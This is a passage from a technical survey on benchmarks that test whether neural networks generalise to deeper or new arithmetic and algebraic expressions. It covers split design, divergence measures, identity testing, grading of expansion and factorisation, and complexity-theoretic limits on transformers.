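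How to interpret a failure at a higher degree depends on the task. If the network receives values for the variables and has to compute the result, the degree makes no difference to a method that works through the gates one by one, so a network that does worse at degree 3 is probably approximating the polynomial as a whole. If the network has to multiply out the brackets, a higher degree means longer products in the answer, and the failure may be due only to that extra length.

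Splits on the number of variables can also keep the shape and the operators the same. The training problems might use any two of $x$, $y$ and $z$, as in $(x + y) \cdot (x + y)$, and the test problems all three, as in $(x + y) \cdot (x + z)$. Each letter has to occur in training, since a new letter would violate the formal condition. A network that fails probably has difficulty keeping several symbols and their values apart. When the task is to expand the formula, the test answers usually also contain more distinct terms, which makes the cause of a failure less clear.

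### Longer numbers and more numbers

Ito and colleagues treat longer numbers as a change in how the leaves are drawn, because the circuit for a sum stays the same when its numbers get longer. Sums of more numbers, by contrast, call for a productive split. Their treatment of longer numbers fits badly with their own condition that the basic elements appear in training. If numbers are the basic elements, a network must have seen 5,867 in training before it has to add 5,867 to something. Taking digits as the basic elements avoids this, but then each number is made of parts, and adding two numbers takes more than one step.

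To add 5,867 and 7,145 on paper, one starts with the last column, where 7 + 5 = 12, and writes 2 and carries 1. The next column gives 6 + 4 + 1 = 11, so one writes 1 and carries 1. The remaining columns give 8 + 1 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 7 + 1 = 13, and the answer is 13,012. Every column requires a sum, the remainder after division by 10 and a carry, and each column after the first also needs the carry from the column to its right. To represent these steps, a circuit needs separate operators for the carry, the remainder and the joining of digits into a number. Ito and colleagues mention a description of long addition by Nouha Dziri and colleagues that uses such operators.

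If a circuit has separate gates for each column, adding two $n$-digit numbers takes a chain of $n$ dependent steps, so longer numbers make the circuit larger and deeper. Evaluating a network on longer numbers then tests productivity, but it tests systematicity if addition is a single gate. The classification therefore depends on the circuit's level of detail. Arithmetic modulo 10 on single digits avoids this ambiguity because it discards the carry.

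Experiments confirm that a network can generalise to adding more numbers without generalising to longer ones. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, trained transformers to add 2 to 10 numbers with 1 to 10 digits each. They tested them on 1,000 problems for each of the 870 combinations of 2 to 30 numbers and 1 to 30 digits. One experiment compared networks of twelve sizes, all of which wrote down a running total after each number. The smallest had one layer and two attention heads, which are attention steps that run side by side. It could add more than 10 numbers, but it failed once the numbers had more than 10 digits.

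The running totals may help to explain this, because they turn a longer list into a longer series of two-number additions. Without them, each digit of the answer depends on a digit from every number in the sum, so a network has to gather information from more places as the list grows. The running totals don't show the carries within each addition. A single score for "length generalisation" would not have shown the difference.

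### Measuring how far apart the sets are

Ito and colleagues list five properties for measuring circuit divergence: size, depth, degree, the way the generator draws numbers for the leaves, and the number of variables. They give no formula for combining these properties, so it is unclear whether two more levels of depth count for more than twenty more edges. They also don't specify how to compare two sets in a single property, and different comparisons can give different answers. If the training depths run from 1 to 8 and all the test problems have depth 8, the average depths differ a great deal, but the training set already includes problems of depth 8. Their diagrams show increasing and "maximal" circuit divergence only as illustrations. For now, it is sensible to report each property separately, as in the grid of sizes and depths.

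The list of five properties also omits how a problem combines its operators. If the problems contain only digits, this is the only difference between the training and test sets in the split that withholds a sum inside a product inside a sum.

An older measure captures exactly this. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, distinguish atoms, which are the basic building blocks of a problem, from compounds, which are combinations of them. For circuits, the atoms could be single gates and the compounds small groups of connected gates. A good split, they argue, keeps the frequencies of the atoms as similar as possible and makes those of the compounds as different as possible. If $p_k$ is the frequency of item $k$ in the training set and $q_k$ its frequency in the test set, they measure the similarity by

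$$C_\alpha = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

The coefficient $C_\alpha$ is 1 when the two sets have identical frequencies and 0 when they have nothing in common, and the divergence is $1 - C_\alpha$. For atoms, $\alpha = 0.5$, which treats both sets alike. For compounds, $\alpha = 0.1$, so whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often it does.

Problems with two operators illustrate the effect. They have three possible compounds: two additions, one addition and one multiplication, or two multiplications. The table gives the frequency of each compound in two possible training sets and one test set.

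| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two additions | 45% | 50% | 10% |
| One of each | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Two multiplications | 45% | 50% | 10% |

In all three sets, half of the operators are additions, so the atom divergence is 0. For training set A, the compound similarity is

$$2 \cdot 0.45^{0.1} \cdot 0.1^{0.9} + 0.1^{0.1} \cdot 0.8^{0.9} \approx 0.232 + 0.650 = 0.882,$$

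and the divergence is about 0.12. For training set B the middle term vanishes, which leaves $2 \cdot 0.5^{0.1} \cdot 0.1^{0.9} \approx 0.235$ and a divergence of about 0.77. Removing the last 10% of mixed problems therefore makes the divergence more than six times as large. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it would have gone only from 0.29 to 0.55. (The full method uses many more compounds and gives them weights, to avoid counting a small one again whenever it occurs inside a larger one.)

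Keysers and colleagues build their splits with a program that starts with empty training and test sets and adds one example at a time, choosing the one that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. Sometimes it removes an example to get out of a dead end. A maximum compound divergence split has the highest compound divergence the program can reach with an atom divergence of at most 0.02. They applied this method to CFQ, their collection of about 239,000 English questions that a network must translate into database queries. Three kinds of network scored above 95% on a random split and below 20% on average on the maximum-divergence splits. Across splits, compound divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, and the difference in length for only 11–22%. *-CFQ* (2020) notes that the same relation holds for networks designed for compositional generalisation.

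So the measure predicts difficulty well, at least for that task, but explains it less well. Ito and colleagues object that a single number does not distinguish between the properties of an algorithm. The CFQ splits support this objection. Their training queries were on average only 73–84% as long as their test queries, so length changed along with the compounds.

High divergence can also make a split unfair. Training set B contains only problems in which both operators are the same, such as (3+2)+7 and (3×2)×7. A network can solve all of them by reading one operator and applying it to all three numbers. This rule fails on problems with mixed operators, but no example in training set B contradicts it. Training set A does contain evidence against the rule, which is also why its divergence is low. Choosing a split only for its high divergence may therefore produce test problems that a network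 cannot learn to solve from the training set.

### Rare problems and missing problems

The mixed problems are rare in training set A and missing from training set B. Voigt and colleagues tested both situations in their 2026 study of networks that write formulas. They call it density generalisation when every kind of formula can occur in training and only the frequencies change. In support generalisation, the test formulas come from a region that the training set leaves out.

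To define such regions, they represented each formula as a point with 32 coordinates, once according to the structure of its tree and once according to the shape of its graph. They then drew a boundary around the centre that enclosed 80% of the formulas. They trained the networks on formulas from inside the boundary and tested them on either new formulas from inside or formulas from outside. The share of formulas that the network found on its first attempt fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside when the boundary was based on tree structure, but was 13.1% in both cases when it was based on graph shape. The formulas outside the boundary are only mildly novel, because they still use familiar operators and have at most six of them.

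These results don't support the assumption behind choosing $\alpha = 0.1$, that missing problems do more damage than rare ones, as a general rule. Changing only the frequencies had lowered the score of the network trained for variety in graphs by about two thirds, whereas leaving structures out altogether caused a drop of less than a third. A problem's distance from the training examples may matter more than whether it is missing or only rare. When Voigt and colleagues tested networks on formulas from a different distribution, the formulas the networks solved were on average closer to the nearest training formula than those they failed on.

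A sampler may also allow a kind of problem without ever producing it. There are 9,694,845 tree shapes with 16 leaves. Of these, 16,384 are chains of depth 15, and only one, the complete tree, has depth 4. If the sampler makes all shapes equally likely, a training set of a million problems has about a 90% chance of containing no tree of depth 4. An experimenter who listed depths 4 to 15 as covered in training would then probably be wrong about depth 4, so it is safer to count the training problems in each cell.

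## Tasks with variables: identity testing, expansion and factorisation

In a problem that contains only digits, a network can replace each solved part with its value, so that (3+2)×7 becomes 5×7 and then a single digit. In $(x+2)(x+3)$, neither bracket has a value until $x$ is known. If the problem gives $x = 4$, the task is arithmetic again. But if the task is to rewrite the expression without brackets, the network has to treat $x+2$ as an object it can copy, move and combine with other expressions.

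Ito and colleagues propose three tasks of this second kind. SymPy, a free Python library for computer algebra, can supply the correct answers.

| Task | Example input | Correct output | How SymPy finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity testing | $(x+2)(x+3)$ and $x^2+5x+6$ | "Same" | Expands the difference of the two expressions and checks whether it is 0 |
| Expansion | $(x+2)(x+3)$ | $x^2+5x+6$ | Multiplies out the brackets and collects terms |
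| Factorisation | $x^2+5x+6$ | $(x+2)(x+3)$ | Runs a factorisation algorithm |

### Testing an identity with numbers

Identity testing can be done without algebra by substituting numbers for the variables and comparing the results. If the results differ, the polynomials are different. Different polynomials can also give the same result, but the Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often this happens. *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (Li and Wu, 2025) traces this shortcut to work by DeMillo and Lipton, Zippel, and Schwartz between 1978 and 1980.

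The lemma concerns a polynomial $f$ in $n$ variables that has degree at most $d$ and is not the zero polynomial. Choose a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set $S$ of field elements. Then

$$\Pr[f(r_1, \dots, r_n) = 0] \le \frac{d}{|S|}.$$

For one variable, this follows from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree $d$ has at most $d$ roots. For several variables, let $x$ be one of them, let $x^k$ be its highest power in $f$, and let $g$ be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies $x^k$. The degree of $g$ is at most $d-k$, so if the lemma holds for $n-1$ variables, random values make $g$ equal 0 with probability at most $(d-k)/|S|$. When $g$ is not 0, $f$ is then a polynomial of degree $k$ in $x$ alone, and at most $k$ of the $|S|$ choices for $x$ make it 0. The two probabilities add up to at most $d/|S|$.

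Two polynomials agree at a point exactly when their difference is 0 there. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 over the integers modulo 23 therefore agree at a random point with probability at most 3/23, or 13%. The probability that they agree at all five of five independent random points is at most $(3/23)^5$, which is below 0.00004. The degree computed gate by gate can be used as $d$, because it is never lower than the true degree.

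A network that can evaluate expressions could therefore pass an identity test without rewriting anything. Li and Wu report that PET, a compiler that speeds up neural networks, uses the same method to find redundant computations. Davis (2021), in *A Flawed Dataset for Symbolic Equation Verification*, raised this objection to an earlier benchmark of true and false equations. He guessed that a few lines of code would reach 99.9999% accuracy on it. He thought it unlikely that the networks had discovered the trick, but difficult to be sure.

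A network that tests identities by substituting numbers, but has no source of random ones, would probably rely on a few fixed values, and 0, 1 and −1 are the easiest to use. Two expressions whose difference is $x^3 - x$ agree at all three. If a network classifies such pairs as identical much more often than other pairs of different polynomials, it is probably substituting those values.

Over a small field, two different polynomials can agree at every point, as $x^2$ and $x$ do modulo 2. This is consistent with the lemma, whose bound is then 2/2. It cannot happen when the modulus is a prime larger than the degree, because the bound is then below 1 and at least one point separates the two polynomials. The modulus has to be prime, since modulo 10 the polynomial $5x^2+5x$ has degree 2 but is 0 at every point. Pairs of different polynomials that agree everywhere could form a separate test set,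 on which substitution always gives the wrong answer.

Another way to rule out substitution is to ask for a proof as well as an answer of "same" or "different". *Neural-Network Guided Expression Transformation* (2019) proves that two expressions are equivalent with a sequence of valid rewriting steps, which a simple program can check by carrying them out. The paper contrasts this with randomised testing, which exists for some kinds of expressions but gives no such proof. A single point at which two polynomials disagree is enough to prove that they are different.

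### Wrong pairs that are almost right

The pairs labelled "different" need as much care as those labelled "same". If the generator draws two polynomials modulo 23 at random, their constant terms differ in 22 out of 23 cases. A network that compares only the constant terms therefore rejects 96% of the "different" pairs and accepts all the "same" pairs, so it scores 98% on a balanced test.

The non-equivalent pairs should therefore be near misses. For example, $(x+2)(x+3)$ could appear with $x^2+6x+5$, which swaps the 5 and the 6 of the correct expansion. Davis recommends making a false equation by applying many valid transformations and only one invalid one. If the true equations go through the same number of transformations, both kinds will look much alike. The generator should vary which term contains the error, because the shortcut would work again if the error were always in the constant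 term. It also has to check with SymPy that the two expressions are not equivalent.

Near misses also make substitution slightly less reliable. Two random polynomials modulo 23 agree at a given point with probability 1/23, or 4.3%. If two polynomials differ only in the coefficient of $xyz$, they agree whenever at least one variable is 0, which happens with probability $1-(22/23)^3$, or 12.5%. This is close to the lemma's upper bound of 13%, but a network can still compensate by testing a few more points.

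The benchmark that Davis criticised comes from Arabshahi, Singh and Anandkumar (2018), in *Combining Symbolic Expressions and Black-box Function Evaluations in Neural Programs*. They started with about 140 known identities from algebra and trigonometry, and produced more true equations by replacing parts of an equation with equal expressions. They made the false equations by changing equations at random, then used SymPy to separate out any that happened to be true.

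Davis points out that these procedures produce recognisably different equations. An equation containing $\sin(\sin(x))$ is almost certainly false, because the procedure for true equations has almost no way to produce that term. An equation such as $\sin^2(x)+\cos^2(x)+2=3$ is very likely true, since it looks like $1+2=3$ with the 1 replaced. The starting list also lacks the general distributive law, $x(y+z) = xy+xz$, which is needed to multiply out brackets.

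### How expansion changes a circuit

The expression $(a+b)(c+d)(e+f)$ has 6 leaves and 5 operators, so its size is 10. Its depth is 3, because a path from $a$ goes through one addition and two multiplications. Expanding it means choosing one letter from each bracket in every possible way:

$$ace + acf + ade + adf + bce + bcf + bde + bdf.$$

The eight products of three letters have 24 leaves, and joining 24 leaves takes 23 operators, so the size is 46. Each product needs two levels of multiplication, and a balanced sum of eight terms needs three levels of addition, so the depth is 5. If the terms are added one after another, the depth is 9. The degree is 3 before and after.

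Expanding a product of $k$ brackets, each the sum of two different letters, turns $2k$ leaves into $k \cdot 2^k$. Ten brackets have 20 leaves, but their expansion has 10,240. In fully bracketed notation, the network would read 77 tokens and write 40,957, so it is important to report output length as well as input size and depth.

Expansion can make an expression smaller. The product $(x+1)(x+(-1))$ has 4 leaves, but its expansion, $x \cdot x+(-1)$, has only 3 because the middle terms cancel. A generator that uses few variables produces more terms that cancel or combine, which makes the answers shorter but requires more arithmetic with coefficients.

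Factorisation reverses this process, and the easiest way to generate problems is to start from the answer. *Equality Saturation Guided by Large Language Models* (2025) describes a generator with two settings, the degree and the number of variables. It picks a random set of variables for each factor, adds up the variables in each set, multiplies the sums and shuffles the expanded result. The task is to recover the product, for example $(x+y)(x+z)$ from $x \cdot x + x \cdot y + x \cdot z + y \cdot z$.

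A data set built this way contains only polynomials that have factors, but 253 of the 529 polynomials $x^2+bx+c$ modulo 23 cannot be split into two factors of degree 1. Training on it therefore gives a network no signal for when to leave a polynomial unfactored. Whether a polynomial factors also depends on the field. Over the real numbers $x^2+1$ has no factors of degree 1, but modulo 5 it equals $(x+2)(x+3)$, so SymPy needs the modulus as an input.

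### Grading equivalent answers

A correct expansion can list its terms in any order, and a correct factorisation its factors. A benchmark can fix a standard order and accept only exact matches, which is simple but also tests whether the network has learned the convention. It can instead accept any equivalent answer. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, does this by checking whether SymPy simplifies the difference between two answers to 0. If SymPy runs out of time, the answer counts as wrong, which could penalise long but correct answers.

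*ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that discover equations, compares this kind of check with evaluation at 1,000 random points. The symbolic check errs only by missing true equivalences, and the numerical check only by accepting false ones, so the symbolic score is a lower bound on the true score and the numerical score is an upper bound. The benchmark's formulas may contain functions other than polynomials. For polynomials over a finite field, expanding both answers and comparing coefficients always determines whether they are equivalent, though it can take a long time.

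For expansion and factorisation, the grader must check the form of the answer as well as its equivalence to the input, because a network that copied its input unchanged would always give an equivalent expression. For expansion, it must check that no brackets remain and that like terms have been collected. For factorisation, it must check that the answer is a product of factors that cannot be split further.

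### Verifying deeper equations

Ito and colleagues propose an experiment on identity testing that separates the training and test circuits by size, depth and degree, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest experiments are older ones on verifying equations. Arabshahi and colleagues used 17,632 equations, about half of them true, with 28 functions that included addition, multiplication, sines and exponentials. In one experiment they trained networks on depths 1 to 3 and tested them on depth 4. In *Recognizing and Verifying Mathematical Equations using Multiplicative Differential Neural Units*, Mali, Ororbia and colleagues (2021) expanded the same 140 identities that Arabshahi and colleagues had used into 41,894 equations, then trained on depths 1 to 7 and tested on depths 8 to 13.

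Both studies compared two kinds of LSTM, an older network design that updates a memory as it reads. An ordinary LSTM reads an equation one symbol at a time. A tree LSTM follows the branches of the equation's tree and uses the same weights wherever the same function occurs.

| Method | Accuracy at depth 4 (Arabshahi and colleagues) | Accuracy at depths 8–13 (Mali and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the more common answer | 55.2% | 51.7% |
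| Ordinary LSTM | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Tree LSTM | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Best network in the study | 96.2% | 89.0% |

The best network in the 2018 study was a tree LSTM that also trained on numerical values of the functions. The best in the 2021 study was a tree network with an added memory. On new equations of depths seen in training, the ordinary LSTM in the 2021 study scored 85.5% and the tree LSTM 93.8%. Both were less accurate on deeper equations, but the tree LSTM's accuracy fell less. The tree LSTM had the advantage of receiving each equation's tree as input, whereas an ordinary LSTM has to work out the structure from the symbols.

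Davis's criticisms make it hard to say what these networks learned. A network that recognises typical fragments of true and false equations could do well on deeper equations that contain the same fragments. Depth is also a poor guide to difficulty in this benchmark. Arabshahi and colleagues themselves note that $1+1+1+1=4$ may be much easier to verify than some shallower equations.

### Learning to rewrite polynomials

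Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models*, included expansion and simplification in a large collection of school mathematics problems. One example chains three functions: the first doubles $x$ and adds 3, the second multiplies the result by −5 and subtracts 8, and the third multiplies by 7 and subtracts 4. The result after two steps is itself an expression, $-10x-23$, and the final answer is $-70x-165$. They generated 2 million training questions for each type of problem and graded the answers character by character. Besides new questions of the same kind, they tested some types on larger numbers or more steps, and found only moderate generalisation. The dataset limited answers to 30 characters, too few for the eight-term expansion above.

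Agarwal, Aditya and Goyal (2021), in *Analyzing the Nuances of Transformers' Polynomial Simplification Abilities*, studied expansion more closely by training small transformers to turn sums of products into a standard form, either in one go or step by step. To keep training and test problems apart, they excluded any training problem with the same final form as a test problem.

With one variable and final coefficients of at most 60, the networks wrote the correct final form directly in 96–98% of cases, depending on the notation. When the coefficients could be as large as 300, the figure fell to 84–86%. In the step-by-step version, more than 80% of the errors with one variable occurred when the network multiplied factors. When Agarwal and colleagues tested arithmetic separately, their networks quickly learned to add numbers of four and nine digits with 99% accuracy, but after 2 million examples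 they got no more than 1% of multiplications right.

In one experiment, a calculator handled the arithmetic, so given $(3x)(4x)$, the network only had to write $[3 \cdot 4]x^2$. For the larger coefficients, this raised the share of problems with every step correct from 84.6% to 95.7%. For polynomials of higher degree, the share was about 91% with or without the calculator. Much of the difficulty with large coefficients was therefore ordinary multiplication, and weak arithmetic could look like weak algebra in an experiment that doesn't separate the two. Working modulo a small prime also makes the arithmetic easier, because it leaves only a few products of coefficients to learn. *CALT* (2025), a software library for training transformers on algebra, includes polynomial multiplication modulo 7, with or without the partial products as intermediate steps.

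Lee, Huh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, studied the opposite direction, from an expanded polynomial to its hidden structure. They trained transformers on polynomial decomposition, which means finding two polynomials that give the original when one is substituted into the other. For example, $x^4+2x^3+4x^2+3x$ is $y^2+3y$ with $y = x^2+x$. The calculation uses the inner polynomial twice, so the task requires reusing an intermediate result, which formulas do not allow. The generator draws both polynomials at random, substitutes one into the other and expands the result.

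In one experiment, a network was trained on a million examples to find the inner polynomial of a composition. The coefficients of the outer polynomial ranged from −5 to 5, and the network was nearly 100% accurate on new problems of this kind. Accuracy fell to 5.67% when the outer coefficients were between 6 and 10 or between −10 and −6, although the inner polynomials came from the same range as before. Further training on new examples, about 2% of the original number, brought accuracy back above 90%.

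Lee and colleagues take this quick recovery as evidence that the network had learned general principles. It suggests that the network had learned something reusable, but a general method for decomposing polynomials would not have failed on slightly larger coefficients. Training on several written forms of the same polynomial, with some terms split in two, reduced the number of new examples needed by 30%.

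Problems with more variables were harder. With two variables, the network's first answer was correct in 11% of cases, but at least one of its 30 most likely answers was correct in 69%. It predicted most symbols with about 90% accuracy but was close to chance on plus and minus signs. Some of this uncertainty is unavoidable because a decomposition is not unique. In the example above, $y^2-3y$ with $y = -x^2-x$ gives the same polynomial. The higher score also comes partly from trying many sign combinations, since 30 attempts nearly cover the 32 combinations of five uncertain signs. The search is still useful when the network does not rank a correct answer first, because one can check each candidate by expanding it.

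Few researchers have trained networks to replace computer algebra altogether. In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) found examples only for integration and Gröbner bases, which are a simplified form of a system of polynomial equations. They also mention a network that recognises equivalent polynomials, whose developers credited much of its improved performance to how they generated the data. Most of the main studies on Gröbner bases used random problems from the same generator for training and testing. For integration, the survey cites an analysis of Lample and Charton's data in which up to 74% of test expressions differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign.

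More often, a network guides an exact algorithm. In *Computational Algebra with Attention* (2025), a transformer predicts which steps will be useful in an algorithm for simplifying polynomial systems, which makes the algorithm about three times as fast as the baseline. A poor prediction wastes time but does not make the result wrong, so the speed-up shows that the predictions are useful but not that the network could do the algebra itself.

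## What theory says transformers can compute and learn

A transformer that fails on deep expressions may have learned the wrong method, or it may have too few layers to carry out a correct one. More training data might fix the first problem but not the second. Theorists can sometimes tell the two apart, because they can prove limits on what a network of a given design can compute, whatever its weights.

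### Layers and dependent steps

A transformer computes all positions in a layer in parallel, using results from the layer before. It can therefore use a value computed in layer 5 only from layer 6 onwards. If each layer evaluates one level of an expression, a network with 12 layers can evaluate 12 levels. Wider layers allow more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence.

However, joining operations together can be faster than solving one level at a time. In ((3+2)×7+1)×4, the four operations turn a value $x$ into $x+2$, $7x$, $x+1$ and $4x$. Modulo 10, the first two combine to give $7x+4$ and the last two give $4x+4$. Joining these gives $4(7x+4)+4$, or $8x$, so $x=3$ gives 4. A network can join all neighbouring pairs at once, so four operations take two rounds and 1,024 take ten.

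### TC0, NC1 and the limit for fixed depth

To find out which problems have such shortcuts, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, in which every value is 0 or 1. A threshold gate takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 if their weighted sum reaches a set value. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with input length. NC1 circuits use gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. NC1 contains TC0 because circuits of that depth can compute a threshold gate's output.

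Transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in TC0. In *Average Attention Transformers and Arithmetic Circuits*, Ehrmuth and Strieker (2026) attribute this result to William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal (2023) and, for a different kind of attention, to Lena Strobl (2023). The main step in each layer is a weighted average over all positions. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can add, multiply and divide numbers of the required precision, so they can compute each layer. Stacking a fixed number of these circuits gives a circuit that still has fixed depth, as TC0 requires.

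Samuel Buss showed in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1. This means the problem is in NC1 and a very simple procedure can translate any other NC1 problem into it. A fixed-depth transformer with limited precision therefore cannot evaluate every Boolean formula unless TC0 contains all of NC1.

The argument carries over to arithmetic modulo 10. If $A$ and $B$ are 0 or 1, then $A \times B$ computes "A and B", and $1 + (9 \times A)$ computes "not A". These two operations can express any Boolean formula, so evaluating arithmetic expressions modulo 10 is at least as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas.

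Whether TC0 and NC1 differ still appears to be an open question. In November, *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) called it a major open problem to show that some explicit task needs more than polynomial size even in threshold circuits of depth two. In April, Chen, Tal and Wang (2026) listed whether TC0 contains all of NEXP, a much larger class than NC1, as an open question. A proof that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size cannot evaluate every formula would have settled both questions.

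Most theorists expect the classes to differ, but widely held assumptions can be wrong. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which many conditional results rested. Some limits on transformers do not depend on unproved assumptions. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024 that a decoder-only transformer with a fixed number $L$ of layers must get wider as its input gets longer to apply $L$ functions from the input in sequence.

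### Why the deepest formulas can be easy

One might expect the limit to affect chains first, since they are the deepest formulas of a given size. In fact a chain modulo 10 is in TC0, however long it is. Multiplying out the earlier example gives

$$3 \cdot 7 \cdot 4 + 2 \cdot 7 \cdot 4 + 1 \cdot 4 = 84 + 56 + 4 = 144,$$

which again ends in 4. Every added digit is multiplied by all the factors that come after it. Modulo 10, the product of those factors depends only on how often each digit occurs among them, and threshold gates can count that in a fixed number of steps. Another round of counting adds up the terms.

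By contrast, complete trees are already as hard as formulas in general. An NC1 circuit has logarithmic depth, so duplicating every reused part gives a tree of the same depth and still polynomial size. With 1,024 leaves, a chain has depth 1,023 and a complete tree has depth 10, but only the complete tree belongs to a family that fixed-depth networks probably cannot evaluate. Depth counts the sequential steps in the obvious method, and a chain can be evaluated much faster by another method.

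Evaluating circuits that reuse results is harder still. For Boolean circuits, this problem is complete for P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the translation into arithmetic modulo 10 works here too. Rewriting such a circuit as a formula does not help in general, because the formula can be exponentially larger.

Reuse is less of a problem when the degree is low. Lance Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that any algebraic circuit whose size and degree are at most polynomial in $n$ can be converted into one with depth proportional to $(\log n)^2$. This conversion does not apply to long runs of repeated squaring, because every gate doubles the degree. A benchmark restricted to formulas therefore leaves out the hardest evaluation problems.

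### More layers, loops and written steps

The limit for fixed depth no longer applies if the number of layers grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that logarithmic growth is enough to decide whether two points in a graph are connected. It is also enough to recognise any regular language, meaning any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in one pass. One such machine tracks the order of five objects as they are rearranged, a task that David Barrington proved complete for NC1 in the 1980s. Therefore, if TC0 and NC1 differ, transformers with logarithmic depth can solve problems that fixed-depth transformers cannot.

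The additional layers can repeat the same block, so a looped transformer gains depth without more weights. With logarithmic growth, doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of repetitions. If a looped transformer solves one level of an expression per pass, as a later section describes, the number of passes equals the depth of the expression. A chain then needs one pass per operation, even though faster methods exist.

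Writing down intermediate steps also adds depth, because each token a network writes becomes part of the input for its next run through all the layers. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026), a study of how language models answer questions about diagrams, summarises how the benefit depends on the number of written tokens. If that number grows only logarithmically with the size of the input, the network can solve only problems that need very little memory, but if it grows polynomially, the network can simulate any circuit of polynomial size. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that, by writing out steps, transformers of constant size can solve arithmetic problems that constant-depth transformers cannot solve without those steps.

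If a network writes down the value of every gate, the number of steps it takes depends on the circuit's size and hardly at all on the circuit's depth. Reusing a gate's value is then no obstacle, because the network can look up the written value when it computes later gates. Whether size or depth better measures difficulty therefore depends on how the network computes its answer.

These results describe how the number of steps must grow as problems get larger. As *Seeing vs. Counting* points out, they do not determine what a particular model can do at a particular size. If every expression in a benchmark has depth 10 or less, the TC0 argument does not rule out a 24-layer network solving them all directly.

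### A transformer that evaluates a circuit it is given

Ehrmuth and Strieker compare transformers with arithmetic circuits without encoding values as zeros and ones. In their transformers, attention averages over the highest-scoring positions. They prove that fixed-depth circuits can compute everything such a transformer computes if the circuits can add any number of values at once, multiply two values and test the sign of a number. Conversely, they construct a transformer with $2K$ layers that evaluates every circuit of this kind up to depth $K$.

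The constructed transformer receives the circuit as a list with one entry for each edge and one for each input or constant. Each edge's entry contains the gates the edge connects, the type of gate it enters, its position among the edges entering that gate, and a value that starts at 0. For (3+2)×7, the list has eight entries: three for the digits, four for the edges into the operators, and one for the edge to a separate output gate. Counting the output gate, the circuit has depth 3, so the transformer needs six layers.

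Each level of the circuit takes two transformer layers. In the first, every edge receives the value of the gate it comes from. In the second, the network adds or multiplies the values of the edges that enter the same gate, depending on the gate's type. Attention returns an average, but an addition gate needs a sum, so the network multiplies the average by the number of edges. It calculates this number by averaging the edges' positions, doubling the result and subtracting 1. With four edges, the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, which gives 4.

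The correspondence is close, but Ehrmuth and Strieker say that it is not a full equivalence. Their transformer evaluates a circuit given as part of its input. This does not imply that a transformer exists for every function such circuits compute, because a family of circuits can use an unrelated circuit for each input length. They also replace the usual feed-forward networks with small arithmetic circuits, since ordinary ones cannot multiply two arbitrary numbers exactly. This limitation does not matter modulo 10, because a feed-forward network can store the 100 entries of the multiplication table. A larger difference from the benchmarks is that the transformer's input specifies which gate feeds which, whereas a network given a written expression must infer this from the brackets.

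### Being able to represent a method and learning it

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. For example, a sum of digits is odd exactly when an odd number of the digits are odd, so a network that gives the last digit of every sum also solves parity, the task of deciding whether a count is odd. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can easily compute parity. But *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers* (Davidovich and Ringel, 2026) cites earlier work in which transformers with standard training often failed on parity problems longer than those in training.

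Xinting Huang and colleagues offer an explanation in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025). They analyse an idealised form of training that favours simple transformers among those that fit all inputs up to some length. They prove that this training eventually finds a solution that also works on longer inputs for tasks that can be programmed in C-RASP, a small language based on counting and comparing counts. A C-RASP program can check whether every opening bracket has a closing one, but it cannot compute parity.

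For a circuit split, this suggests that a transformer with a fixed number of layers will have trouble with sums longer than those in training if it has to answer immediately, even though a constant-depth circuit could compute them. It should do better on tasks that only require comparing counts, such as finding the innermost brackets. The prediction does not apply to networks that loop or write down their steps, because these can break a long sum into short ones.

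### The coverage principle

*The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed predictions for new combinations at a familiar length. It examines which answers a learner could work out solely by swapping parts of problems that the training examples show to be interchangeable.

Suppose the training set contains (3+2)×7 and (1+4)×7, which both have the answer 5 modulo 10. This is one piece of evidence that 3+2 and 1+4 are interchangeable. If the training set also contains (3+2)+6, with the answer 1, the learner can infer that (1+4)+6 has the answer 1 as well. Two fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if they share at least $k$ contexts in the training set and the answers agree in every one. The $k$-coverage of a training set consists of all the problems reachable from a training problem by repeatedly swapping functionally $k$-equivalent fragments. According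 to the principle, the training set does not determine such a learner's answers outside the coverage.

To test this, they trained a version of GPT-2, an early language model, on problems of the form $f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$. The two functions were random tables over 50 symbols, so the network had no laws of arithmetic to exploit. Training could include 70% of the possible inputs to each table. With 5,000 training examples, every test problem that used only familiar table entries was within the coverage for $k=1$, but in practice a single shared context was not enough. In a run with 10,000 examples, the network learned test problems with many shared contexts much sooner than those with few. On problems that required an unfamiliar table entry, its accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2% throughout.

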